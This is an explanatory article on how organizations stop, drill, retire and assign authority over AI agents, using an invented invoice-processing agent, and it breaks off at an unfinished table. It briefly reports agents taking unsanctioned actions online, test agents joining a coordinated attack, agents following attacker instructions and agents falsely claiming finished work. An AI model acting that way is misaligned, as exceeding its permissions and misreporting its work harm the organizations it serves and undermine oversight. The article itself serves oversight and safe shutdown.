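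An immediate stop is safer when the agent's next action could cause serious, irreversible harm, or when its own behavior is the reason for stopping it. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions should not be left to wind down its own work. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute stopped test agents that had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. After the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that an emergency stop may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

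The retailer can often combine the two. It can immediately block payments and outgoing email to prevent further harm, while leaving the agent enough access to finish its notes and list its open work for whoever has to clear up. If the retailer suspects an attack, it should cut the remaining access too, because the agent could still leak what it reads. In either case, the retailer should keep the session's records, because deleting the session to stop the agent would remove the evidence of which payments and queries it had sent.

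### A stand-down drill for the invoice agent

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed in November 2026 that organizations run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to their systems. The drill checks that once an agent receives an order to stop, it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. It should cover agents working together, because testing one agent at a time can miss what a group does. In OpenAI's security tests in July, about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately joined an attack on Hugging Face.

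In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for testing this. An authorized employee assigns a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as evidence, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

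The retailer can run this drill with test invoices and its own bank account. It first sets up the situations most likely to produce late effects: a payment scheduled for the next morning, a payment request sent seconds before the stop order, an accounts query and a purchasing query with the second agent, and another run due to start in an hour. The person with authority to stop the agent then gives the order while the agent is halfway through an invoice.

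| Step | What the retailer checks | The drill fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the authority | An administrator requests a new payment token in the agent's name. | The server issues one. |
| Block new effects | An administrator resends a harmless old request to the payment system, the accounting system and the mail server. | Any of them accepts it. |
| Account for scheduled payments | The accounts manager compares the agent's list with the bank's, payment by payment, and marks each one "keep" or "cancel". | The bank holds a payment that nobody has reviewed, or makes one that the manager cancelled. |
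| Account for messages in transit | A script matches every request and query to one final outcome. | A message has no outcome, or more than one. |
| Stop delegated work | Someone reads the mail server's log for the second agent and any helpers. | A new email goes out about the accounts query, or the purchasing query stops. |
| Wait | The retailer watches past the start of the next run and the date of the test payment. | A run starts, or money moves without approval. |
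| Report | Someone who did not run the agent records the verdict and the time each step took. | The report relies on the agent's own statement that it has stopped. |

The retailer should decide how to handle scheduled payments before an emergency, because hundreds can be waiting when the agent is stopped. If the agent schedules 40 payments each working day for dates 20 working days ahead, about 800 are waiting at any time. Cancelling them all could leave hundreds of suppliers unpaid, while keeping them all could send money to the wrong accounts. If the retailer is stopping the agent for maintenance, it can keep the payments and check a sample. If the agent has been following a false instruction, the retailer should hold every payment scheduled since that instruction arrived and review each one.

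Whether the block stops these payments depends on which system holds them. If the bank has accepted a payment and will make it on the due date without further authorization, a later block will not stop it, and the retailer must cancel it with the bank. If the accounting system holds the payment and will send it under the agent's authority on the due date, the block will stop it. The block will also stop the correct payments, so the accounts department would have to approve those again under its own authority. The retailer should use the drill to find out which arrangement it has, since many of its staff may not know.

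The retailer should also time the whole response. Eurasia Review recommends measuring how long it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do, deliver the instruction and confirm its effect. Suppose these steps take 10, 15, 5 and 20 minutes, and the bank releases payments at 16:00. If a fault begins at 15:00, the retailer has confirmed the stop by 15:50. If it begins at 15:20, the blocks are in place by 15:50, but the retailer doesn't learn whether they worked until 16:10. Averages can hide late responses. Four drills that take 20, 20, 20 and 120 minutes average 45 minutes, which is within a one-hour deadline even though one drill missed it by an hour.

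After a drill in which every connection works, the retailer could run a harder one by disconnecting one gateway, as Liu and colleagues did, or by restarting the payment system after installing the block. If the mail provider then can't show whether a queued email went out, the result is "indeterminate", and the retailer should fix that problem before giving the agent real access. Eurasia Review advises reassessing after any new model, added tool, wider permission or change in delegation.

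Restarting the agent afterwards requires a new grant of authority. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, a retired version never becomes active again, so the block still stops an old request that arrives weeks later. If the retailer lifted the block instead, that request could go through along with the new work.

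## Deciding to retire an agent and carrying it out

Retiring an agent means deciding that it won't go back to work, while a stopped agent can resume under a new grant of authority. The retailer is due to review the invoice agent's standing duty on 30 September, and the accounts manager could then retire the agent, repair it, narrow its access or suspend it.

### Grounds for retirement

| Ground | Evidence that it applies | When something milder is better |
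|---|---|---|
| The purpose has ended | Someone has accepted the finished work, or the business activity has stopped. | Suspend the agent if similar work is likely soon, such as another backlog. |
| Poor results | Later checks show more errors in accepted work than the owner is willing to tolerate. | Repair it if most errors have one cause, such as a missing rule on freight charges. |
| Cost | The costs that would end with the agent exceed what it brings in. | Repair it if a cheaper model or fewer runs would close the gap. |
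| Replacement | A successor has handled the same cases at least as well for a trial period. | Suspend the old agent until the successor has been through a month-end. |
| Disuse | Nobody has used the agent for a full business cycle, and nobody expects to. | Suspend it if the work is rare but important. |
| Changed risk | A new tool, model, rule or kind of attack means the agent could now do more harm than the organization accepts. | Narrow its access if the danger comes from one permission. |
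| No owner | Nobody accepts responsibility for the agent when asked. | Suspend it while the organization looks for a new owner. |

Some grounds for retiring an agent are more urgent than others. An agent that loses a little money can run until the end of the month, but if the risk from an agent changes, someone may need to cut its access the same day and decide about retirement later.

A scale of autonomy makes it easier to plan how to narrow an agent's access. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, sorts agents into four levels. At the first, an agent only reads data. At the second, it drafts proposals that people carry out themselves. At the third, it acts once a person has approved each action, and at the fourth, it acts alone within set limits. If the invoice agent matches invoices well but schedules too many wrong payments, the retailer could take away its payment access and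 have it draft payments for a clerk to enter. Having a clerk approve each payment before the agent makes it would be a smaller change, perhaps too small. Gartner warns that approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue, and a clerk who approves 40 payments a day may soon stop reading them.

An agent can keep its instructions, notes and credentials through several changes of model, so replacing its model is different from retiring the agent. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), technology executives put the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months. Asked why they retire or replace models, 71 percent cited better models and 60 percent cited changing business needs. The retailer should retest the agent after each model change, but has no reason to retire it if the tests go well.

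An agent without an owner is harder to judge, because nobody can say whether its purpose has ended. The problem appears to be widespread. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that responsibility for agents' logins and access was fragmented at most organizations. Deleting an ownerless agent immediately could break something important, but if it keeps running, nobody will notice its mistakes. The safest first step is usually to suspend it, after checking its recent activity to make sure that suspension will not do serious harm.

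### Idle agents that are still needed

Disuse is the easiest reason to retire an agent to measure, since software can record when each agent last ran. *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends automatically flagging agents that have been inactive for a set period. Before retiring a flagged agent, the owner should check whether it does seasonal work or work that is rare but critical. AWS's examples are agents for tax season, quarterly reports and disaster recovery, which are idle most of the time.

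A check of only recent activity will usually miss an agent that works only briefly each year. Suppose a tax agent works for two weeks a year and an administrator checks the last 60 days of activity on a randomly chosen date. The check will find activity on about 74 of the 365 possible dates. On the other 80 percent, the agent will appear unused.

The owner can avoid this mistake by recording when the agent is supposed to work. An agent that is supposed to run every April is a candidate for retirement if it did nothing last April, even if it ran in September. A disaster-recovery agent has no due date, so the organization can judge it only by testing it and checking whether the system it is meant to restore still exists.

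An organization can keep an agent without giving it live access all year. It can suspend the tax agent and withdraw its credentials in May, then issue new ones in March. For disaster recovery, someone must be able to issue the credentials quickly, possibly while the usual login system is down.

Frequent activity can also make an unneeded agent look useful. An agent that writes a report every morning looks busy even if nobody has opened the report for months. For scheduled agents, the organization should count how often people or other systems use the output, because the number of runs reflects only the schedule.

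### An invented calculation

Suppose the accounts manager estimates before the September review that the invoice agent saves 60 hours of staff time a month. At $40 an hour, that time is worth $2,400. The agent costs $2,700 a month, made up of $1,500 for model calls, $700 for staff who check its work and $500 for its share of a software subscription. The retailer loses $300 a month by keeping it. Retiring the agent would cost $3,000, mostly in staff time, so the retailer would recover that cost in ten months.

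A fairly small error in one estimate could reverse the decision:

| What turns out to be true | Monthly result of keeping the agent | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are correct. | A loss of $300 | Retire it. This pays back in ten months. |
| The agent saves 70 hours, not 60. | A gain of $100 | Keep it. |
| The retailer would go on paying the full subscription without the agent. | A gain of $200 | Keep it. |
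| A cheaper model does the work equally well at half the price. | A gain of $450 | Change the model. |
| Each month there is also a 1 percent chance of a wrong payment that costs $50,000. | An expected loss of $800 | Narrow its payment access, or retire it. Retirement pays back in under four months. |

The accounts manager should check the subscription first, because that only requires asking the supplier whether the bill will fall if the agent is retired. If it won't, the $500 is not a reason to retire the agent. The hours saved are harder to establish, and the decision changes at 67.5 hours, only 12.5 percent above the estimate. Timing staff for a week while they process invoices by hand would give a better figure than asking them to guess.

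The ten-month payback is also based on the assumption that keeping the agent would avoid the $3,000. If the retailer will have to retire the agent eventually, for instance because the supplier is withdrawing its model, payback is the wrong test, because waiting would only postpone that expense and lose the retailer $300 a month.

### How many organizations know which agents they have

An organization can't review an agent it doesn't know about. The most detailed figures on this come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey report by a non-profit security body. IBM (2026) and Gartner have published other figures that people often quote alongside it, though the evidence behind them varies:

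| Figure | Basis | Published or paid for by |
|---|---|---|
| 82 percent discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. | Online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, paid by Token Security |
| 21 percent have a formal process for decommissioning agents. | The same survey | The same |
| 19 percent are highly confident that they fully retire their agents. | The same survey | The same |
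| 70 percent of technology executives report that teams deploy technology faster than IT can track. | Survey of 2,000 executives, January to April 2026 | IBM, with Oxford Economics |
| 18 percent keep a current and complete inventory of their agents. | No report title, sample or date given | IBM |
| 40 percent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they find only after incidents. | A forecast, with no sample or method given | Gartner |

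Token Security, which sponsored the survey, sells software that finds agents and manages their life cycle. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses that the company also helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Token Security benefits from results that make the problem look large, so an independent survey would be useful. The press release headline also goes further than the survey by saying that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents. An organization that discovered an unknown agent in the past may or may not still have others.

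Even so, the survey gives good reason to doubt organizations' confidence in their own lists. Of the respondents, 68 percent said they were highly confident that they could see their agents. If all respondents answered both questions, at least half must have been highly confident and also discovered an agent they hadn't known about. Respondents reported better practice earlier in an agent's life, when 59 percent documented its purpose and 68 percent reviewed its permissions. Some of the 79 percent without formal decommissioning may still retire agents informally.

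The 18 percent figure for inventories is weaker evidence. IBM attributes it to research by its Institute for Business Value without saying which study, so it may not come from the survey of 2,000 executives. IBM also sells software for managing agents. Gartner's 40 percent is a prediction that combines agents that organizations will retire with agents that will only lose some autonomy, so even if it proves accurate, it won't show how many organizations retired an agent.

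A large organization needs software to pick out the agents that require a person's attention, because it has too many to review by hand. The executives in IBM's survey expect their organizations to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, an increase of 38 percent, which implies about 1,200 now. AWS recommends reviewing the whole inventory every quarter. At 20 minutes per agent, reviewing 1,200 agents would take 400 hours each time.

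### Knight Capital and the code nobody removed

These surveys don't measure the losses caused by forgotten agents. The clearest record of a loss from disused automation is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which describes a 2012 incident involving ordinary trading software.

Knight was a broker whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One function, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which was left with no working way to stop.

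In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran this system. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Within 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of small orders to process 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares. It eventually lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

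The attempted repair made the problem worse. While the system was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

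Power Peg had no language model and made no plans, so the case doesn't show how often disused agents cause harm, but the conditions that made it dangerous can easily arise with agents. An organization may switch off an agent without removing its program or its access to live systems, then give its old account or trigger to something new. Organizations should therefore not reuse a retired agent's identifiers. They should also check every place where the agent was installed and work out what an emergency rollback would bring back, because restoring last month's settings after a fault could restart an agent that was retired last week.

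### The retirement procedure

In practice, retirement is a sequence of steps, and the order matters because some of them cannot be undone. For the invoice agent it could go like this:

1. **Inventory.** An administrator lists the agent's configuration, credentials, schedules, notes and helpers, along with every system that reads its output. According to IT Brew, the databases that IT departments already keep of their equipment and software can help to find these connections.
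2. **Review of recent activity.** Someone compares what the agent has been doing with what its owner believes it does. An executive at Concentrix recommends reading the last 60 days of activity. For work with a longer cycle, the review should cover the whole cycle.
3. **Notice to users.** The accounts manager tells the accounts and purchasing departments when the agent will stop and who will take over, and asks what else depends on it.
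4. **No new work.** The retailer closes the schedule and sends each day's 40 invoices to staff or to a successor.
5. **Completion or transfer of open work.** The agent finishes the invoices it has started. Each unanswered supplier query goes to a named person. Someone decides which scheduled payments should go ahead.
6. **Removal of access.** An administrator revokes the agent's keys and tokens and removes any setting that makes another service trust its login. The administrator then confirms that nothing can still act under the old authority.
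7. **Suspension under observation.** The retailer watches for failures and complaints, at least until the next month-end.
8. **Archiving.** The retailer stores the instructions, the history of versions and the records of decisions where the finance department can find them.
9. **Deletion.** Someone deletes what the retailer has no reason to keep, including copies.

If the retailer is retiring the agent because it is dangerous, the sixth step comes first and the open work has to wait.

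Shared credentials can delay the sixth step. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance software company Sprinto, describes a token that an agent shares with two other automations. Nobody can tell which permissions belong to which automation, and revoking the token would break the two still in use, so the administrator has to give them their own credentials first. An executive at the AI company AnswerRocket recommends giving every agent its own key from the start, which also makes it possible to trace a sudden rise in charges to the agent responsible.

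AWS assigns each agent in a portfolio one of four states: active, under review, deprecated or decommissioned. This lets a manager see how many agents are being retired, but AWS leaves each organization to decide what moves an agent from one state to the next. The practitioners whom IT Brew interviewed describe what to do with a single agent but offer no labels for tracking hundreds. The two approaches can be combined by counting the first two steps above as "under review", the next three as "deprecated" and the rest as "decommissioned". The last state would then include both an agent that the retailer could restore tomorrow and one that it has deleted, so it would be clearer to divide it in two.

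The practitioners also disagree about how much of a retired agent to keep. The Concentrix executive advises archiving its instructions, knowledge articles and restrictions so that the organization can bring it back quickly. A security director at the technology company Insight recommends cleaning up almost as though the agent had never existed. Each recommendation suits different parts of an agent. Working credentials, schedules and trust settings are dangerous and easy to recreate, so they should be removed early. Instructions and records can't act on anything by themselves, and the organization may need them, so they should be kept. How long to keep the records is still disputed.

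Sprinto's article proposes that the retirement record include two timestamps, one for when the organization disabled the agent's identity and one for when anything last acted under it. If the second is later, something is still running or still has access. However, a payment that the bank accepted before retirement may leave the account weeks afterwards, so the record should list such payments in advance to make any other late action stand out.

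### What outlives the agent

Information deleted from an agent's main memory store can persist in material derived from it. If the invoice agent once summarized a supplier's emails in a note and passed the note to the second agent, deleting the emails leaves both agents with a copy of the summary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and finds that researchers have concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how they discard it.

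Scheduled jobs are easier to find, as long as someone looks beyond the agent's own schedule. The agent may have set a reminder in a shared calendar or asked another agent to follow up with a supplier next week.

Other systems may also depend on work that nobody assigned to the agent. Sprinto's article gives the hypothetical example of an agent that keeps a customer's record up to date and a renewal system that reads the record every Monday. After the agent is gone, the renewal system keeps running and sends a quote based on weeks-old information. Nothing fails, so watching for error messages while the agent is suspended would not reveal the problem. The retailer can look for such dependence by checking which systems read the data that the agent used to write. It can also have those systems reject records older than a set limit, so that outdated data causes a visible error.

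An agent's decisions can matter the longest after it is retired. In another of the article's examples, an agent helps a lender decide who qualifies for a loan for 18 months before a more accurate model replaces it. Two years later, a lawyer asks why the agent refused one applicant. The lender has a record of the refusal but may have lost the reasons, because staff have overwritten the agent's instructions and the logs have expired.

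To answer, the lender needs to know which model and instructions were in use on the day of the refusal, what data the agent received, which tools it called and what lending policy applied. A copy of the agent's final configuration would not help if the instructions had changed since. The lender also could not reliably find out by running the old agent again, even if the model were still available, because an agent can take a different path through the same task each time. The lender therefore has to save this information whenever the agent makes a decision, rather than waiting until it retires the agent.

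Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for everything that a withdrawn AI system leaves behind in an institution. He distinguishes six kinds of debris:

- lasting distrust of the institution
- responsibility that nobody has accepted
- skills that staff have lost
- records that still contain the system's classifications
- procedures that still assume its output
- unremedied harm to particular people

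At the retailer, clerks who haven't matched an invoice by hand in a year may be slow and make mistakes. The accounting system may still label a supplier "frequent duplicates" because of an error the agent made in May. Removing the agent fixes neither problem, so someone has to retrain the clerks and review the labels.

Frimpong's strongest case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims, with dual nationality as one risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The algorithm was already out of use when the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. The case shows that switching off a system leaves its past decisions in force,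 though it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because officials' conduct caused much of the harm.

Frimpong's other case has less evidence behind it. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down applications from women, but no public evidence shows whether the tool had a lasting influence on the company's recruiters. Frimpong acknowledges that any claim that it did is an inference.

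Frimpong also proposes a 13-step withdrawal protocol. The organization saves the system's outputs and decision logs, checks whether its own data and working practices still reflect the system, and keeps a way for people to appeal past decisions. It also names an officer responsible for whatever remains. Frimpong has not tested the protocol, and he sees its requirement that organizations document their own failures as an obstacle to its use. For a low-risk agent, such as one that formats meeting notes, most of the steps would be wasted effort. They make more sense where an agent has influenced decisions about loans, jobs or benefits.

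### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The records that explain a decision often contain a lot of personal data. For the loan refusal, the data the agent saw may include the applicant's income, debts and address. Keeping all of it indefinitely exposes her to leaks and misuse. But if the lender deletes everything on the day the agent is retired, it can't explain the refusal, and the applicant loses records she may need to show that the refusal was wrong.

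Much of the conflict disappears once the organization stops treating an agent's records as a single block:

| Record | Why someone might need it | A reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each decision, with its inputs, versions and policy | To explain, defend or correct the decision | Keep it in an archive that few people can open, and delete it when the time for challenges has passed. |
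| Full history of the agent's conversations and tool calls | To investigate an error or a suspected attack | Copy the parts that bear on decisions into the decision record, and delete the rest after a shorter period. |
| Notes, stored search results and other working memory | To show what influenced a decision | Keep a dated copy of any entry the agent used in a decision, and delete the others at retirement. |
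| Credentials | None once the agent has stopped | Revoke them, and keep only a list of what each one opened. |

The organization can also store less by having the decision record refer to data it already keeps. For example, the record can refer to the applicant's income in the lender's main database without copying it. This works only if the database keeps past values with their dates. Otherwise, the reference will lead to her current income instead of the income the lender used when it refused her two years ago.

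A month after the refusal, the applicant may ask the lender to delete all her data. If the lender does so, it can no longer explain its decision. What the law allows or requires depends on the country and the type of decision, so the lender's lawyers should set the retention periods before the agent starts work. If a dispute is already under way, the lender should suspend deletion of the records concerned and keep the normal retention periods for everyone else's records.

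Deletion should be the last step because it can't be reversed and someone may need the records during the earlier steps. Whoever carries it out should have the list of data stores from the original inventory, including backups and any notes the agent passed to other agents. They can then check the deletion by searching each store for the names of a few customers or suppliers whose data should be gone, since a successful deletion in one store doesn't mean that copies in another are gone.

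## Who decides inside the organization

An organization can check, stop or retire an agent only if somebody has the authority to decide. At the retailer, the employee who set up the invoice agent has changed jobs, the accounts manager relies on the agent, the IT staff run it, and the purchasing department uses the second agent too. If the invoice agent behaves oddly, each of them may wait for another to act.

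### Six decisions

The table gives a reasonable starting point for dividing decisions about an agent among people. One person could make them all, but they require different knowledge, and some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. The user is whoever asked for the work or relies on it, and the owner is the named person accountable for the agent.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason | Main alternative |
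|---|---|---|---|
| Accept work as finished | The user, or the owner if the work has no single user | They know what the work was for. | An evaluator accepts routine batches, and the user checks a sample. |
| Renew access | The owner | The owner knows whether the need continues. | A program renews short grants while set conditions hold. |
| Pause | Any user, the owner, the operations team, the security team or the agent itself | Whoever notices a fault first can limit the damage. | Only trained operators, if a stop could itself hurt people. |
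| Restart | The owner, plus the security team after a suspected attack or unauthorized action | Someone has to know the cause and confirm the repair. | Whoever paused the agent, if it can do little harm. |
| Retire | The owner, after hearing from everyone who depends on the agent. Risk staff can also order it. | The owner knows the agent's purpose, and risk staff can act if the owner will not. | A committee reviews all the organization's agents together. |
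| Delete | Risk or legal staff | Deletion is permanent and can destroy evidence. | Software deletes records when their retention period ends. |

The operations team usually carries out these decisions because it controls the systems. But being able to revoke a token does not give an administrator the authority to decide that the retailer no longer needs the agent.

The agent has authority over only one of the six decisions, which is to stop itself and ask for help. This usually causes only a delay. The agent should not accept its own work, because agents often claim to have finished when they haven't, and it should not renew its own access. It also should not restart itself, because whatever caused the pause may also affect its judgment about whether the problem is over.

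In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. If the company can assign only one decision to someone other than the person who most wants the agent running, it should probably be whether to restart the agent after a harmful error.

### How current guidance divides the authority

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing agents' identities and access, implements a similar division through software permissions. It defines three roles. An "owner" is a technical administrator who sets up the agent and manages its credentials. A "sponsor", closer to what others call an owner, is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organization still needs it. A "manager" can request access for an agent's user account but cannot change or delete the agent.

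| Action in Entra Agent ID | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it so that someone can still restore it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it permanently | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft's documentation originally said that sponsors could enable and disable agents. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation, shows that in September Microsoft removed the reference to enabling. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to re-enable it. An organization that relies on this division of permissions should test it with a harmless agent.

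Microsoft requires every new agent to have a sponsor, but owners are optional. If an agent has no owner, its sponsor can disable it on a Saturday, but only an administrator can re-enable it. Microsoft lists two administrator roles that can manage any agent, so the retailer should find out who holds them before it needs an agent re-enabled.

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends naming a subject-matter expert responsible for an agent's behavior, performance and eventual retirement. It places each agent in one of five stages: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. Moving an agent to the next stage requires written criteria, approval from roles the organization chooses, and a record of who made the change. A separate process covers the emergency switch, which withdraws the agent's permissions and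 halts it.

AWS's five stages don't include a pause. An agent halted in an emergency stays listed under "production" or moves to "deprecated", which implies that it will not return. An organization that adopts the list should add a "suspended" stage and write down who can move an agent out of it.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organizations assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and that they have a process for decommissioning systems safely. It does not say which job should carry that responsibility.

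In January, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced a guidance framework specifically for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the responsible authority updated it on 20 May with case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from other suppliers and people's tendency to trust automated output too much. Rajah & Tann Asia, another law firm, says the framework's measures include human approval at significant checkpoints and human audits alongside automated monitoring. Restarting an agent after a harmful error would be a natural point to require such approval.

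Both cloud companies want a named person to be accountable for each agent. Only Microsoft's permissions clearly separate the power to pause an agent from the power to restart it. They show that a product can enforce this separation, but they don't show that organizations that follow it have fewer accidents.

### Why many people may pause and few may restart

The first person to notice a fault may be a clerk, or someone in another department who receives a strange email. That person rarely knows the cause, but doesn't need to in order to stop the agent. A mistaken pause tends to be noticed quickly because work stops and people complain, while a mistaken restart can let the fault continue for weeks.

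The more people who can restart a paused agent, the more likely it is that one of them will lose patience and restart it before the repair is complete. Suppose ten people can restart it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so too early. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With two people, it is 19 percent.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to let many people pause the agent. If each of ten people has a 2 percent chance of stopping the agent needlessly in a given month, the chance of at least one needless stop that month is 18 percent. With a hundred people, it is 87 percent. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent, and up to five of these can be groups, whose members all have a sponsor's rights.

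Needless stops matter most for important services. If a payroll agent stops on the last working day of the month, employees may miss their rent payments, and restarting the agent on Monday will not undo that. A stop can also affect other organizations. In Microsoft Entra, organizations create agents from templates called blueprints. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the product's documentation, reports a warning that disabling a blueprint everywhere can cause related agents in other organizations' accounts to fail.

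An organization can often solve this by limiting what a pause does instead of who can order one. The retailer could let any clerk block new payments while the agent continues to read and match invoices, and let only the operations or security team halt it completely. It could also keep a manual procedure for urgent payments. If even a partial stop could injure someone, as with an agent that assigns ambulances, it is better to let only a small group of trained operators order one and to keep at least one of them on duty at all times.

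### Two hours without the owner

Suppose that at 14:00 a clerk sees the invoice agent make what looks like a duplicate payment. The accounts manager is on a flight until 16:00. In this invented case, the clerk can stop the agent now or wait:

| | The fault is real | It is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | $300 in delayed work | $300 in delayed work |
| Wait two hours | $1,000 in wrong payments | No cost |

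Waiting costs, on average, 1,000 times the probability that the fault is real, and stopping costs 300. The clerk should therefore stop the agent when that probability is above 30 percent.

Near that threshold, about seven in ten stops will be needless, even though the rule is working as intended. If a manager reprimands clerks for false alarms, they will learn to wait, which costs the retailer more than stopping whenever p is above 30 percent.

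A cheaper pause lowers the threshold. If blocking payments costs only $100 and prevents the same loss, the clerk should block them when p is above 10 percent.

A slow restart raises it. Suppose the delayed work costs $150 an hour, and only a committee that meets the next morning can restart the agent. A false alarm then stops the agent for ten working hours and costs $1,500. If the fault is real, stopping early still costs only an extra $300, because the manager would have stopped the agent at 16:00 anyway. The clerk should now stop the agent only when

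1,000p > 300p + 1,500(1 − p)

which means that p is above about 68 percent. A strict restart rule can therefore discourage people from pausing. Few people should be able to restart the agent, but one of them has to be available quickly.

The clerk can't calculate p in the moment, so the operations team should estimate it beforehand from its records. If 12 of the last 30 alerts about duplicate payments were real, the estimate is 40 percent, and the written instruction for that alert should be to stop the agent first. Thirty alerts give only a rough estimate, so the team should update it as more arrive.

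### When the owner has left

An orphaned agent still exists or holds access but has no current owner. A commentary in SC Media warns against automatically shutting down every agent associated with a departing employee, but also against leaving unknown agents running, so someone has to decide about each one.

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that if a sponsor leaves the organization, the service automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. The employee at the retailer only changed jobs. For such moves, Microsoft offers workflow tasks that transfer sponsorship to the manager and email the manager and any co-sponsors, but an administrator has to configure them first.

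An automatic transfer puts a name on the record, but the person named may know nothing about the agent. A manager whose ten employees each created five agents could inherit 50. The retailer should treat the manager as a temporary owner, with 30 days to accept the agent, find another owner or retire it. Nobody should widen the agent's access until the manager decides. If the 30 days pass without a decision, the operations team checks the agent's recent activity and suspends the agent.

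The decision table still works for pausing an orphaned agent, because several people besides the owner can pause it. Nobody can restart the agent until a new owner accepts it. This restriction gives any department that wants the agent back a reason to supply an owner, though it may seem obstructive.

It is easier to avoid leaving the agent without an owner in the first place. The retailer can assign ownership to the post of accounts manager and name a deputy. Microsoft also accepts certain groups as sponsors, and a group remains when one member leaves. But in a group of 30, everyone may assume that someone else is watching the agent, so the group should name one person responsible for it.

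### When two departments disagree

The accounts and purchasing departments share the second agent. Suppose it sends three suppliers the wrong bank details. Accounts wants to shut it down, but purchasing needs it to ask about late deliveries and has seen no errors.

Each department should be able to pause the work it assigned. Accounts can withdraw the authority it gave the agent and leave purchasing's delivery queries running. If the same fault could affect those queries, either department should be able to pause the whole agent. Purchasing would lose a few hours of work, but without the pause accounts could lose money to a fraudster.

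Both departments should have to agree before the whole agent is restarted. If they still disagree after, say, one working day, the decision should go to a person who manages both. Without that deadline, either department could block the restart indefinitely. Microsoft's permissions similarly pass a dispute between two sponsors to an owner or an administrator, because either sponsor can disable the agent but neither can re-enable it.

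Retirement needs its own rule, because one department may want to end an agent that another still finds useful. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* recommends recording which teams depend on each agent and deciding on evidence of use, cost and business value "rather than team-level preference". If the department that wants to keep the agent can show that it is worth keeping, that department can become the sole owner and pay the full cost. If it refuses to pay, that is some evidence that it values the agent less than it claimed.

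### When the owner's targets depend on the agent

Suppose the accounts manager earns a bonus based on the number of invoices the department processes per clerk. Retiring the invoice agent would reduce that number, so the manager has a reason to renew the agent's access without much thought, describe its errors as isolated and restart it quickly after a pause.

This is the hardest case for the table, which gives the owner all three of those decisions. It is better to keep the manager as owner and add a check from outside the department, because removing the manager from the decisions would solve the conflict but lose the person who knows the work best. Risk staff can take the error figures directly from the accounting system instead of from the manager's summary. After a harmful error, someone whose pay does not depend on the agent should also approve the restart. The retailer could reduce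 the conflict at its source by counting only the invoices that the department pays correctly.

People outside the department have interests too. A security team that takes the blame for every incident, but not for late invoices, may keep an agent paused too long. The retailer could give the team two working days to list what has to change before a restart. If the owner disputes the list, an executive responsible for both incident losses and delays should decide.

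### If nobody decides

Even a clear assignment fails if the person is on holiday, overlooks the message or puts off the decision. Each decision therefore needs a deadline and a default:

| Decision | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|
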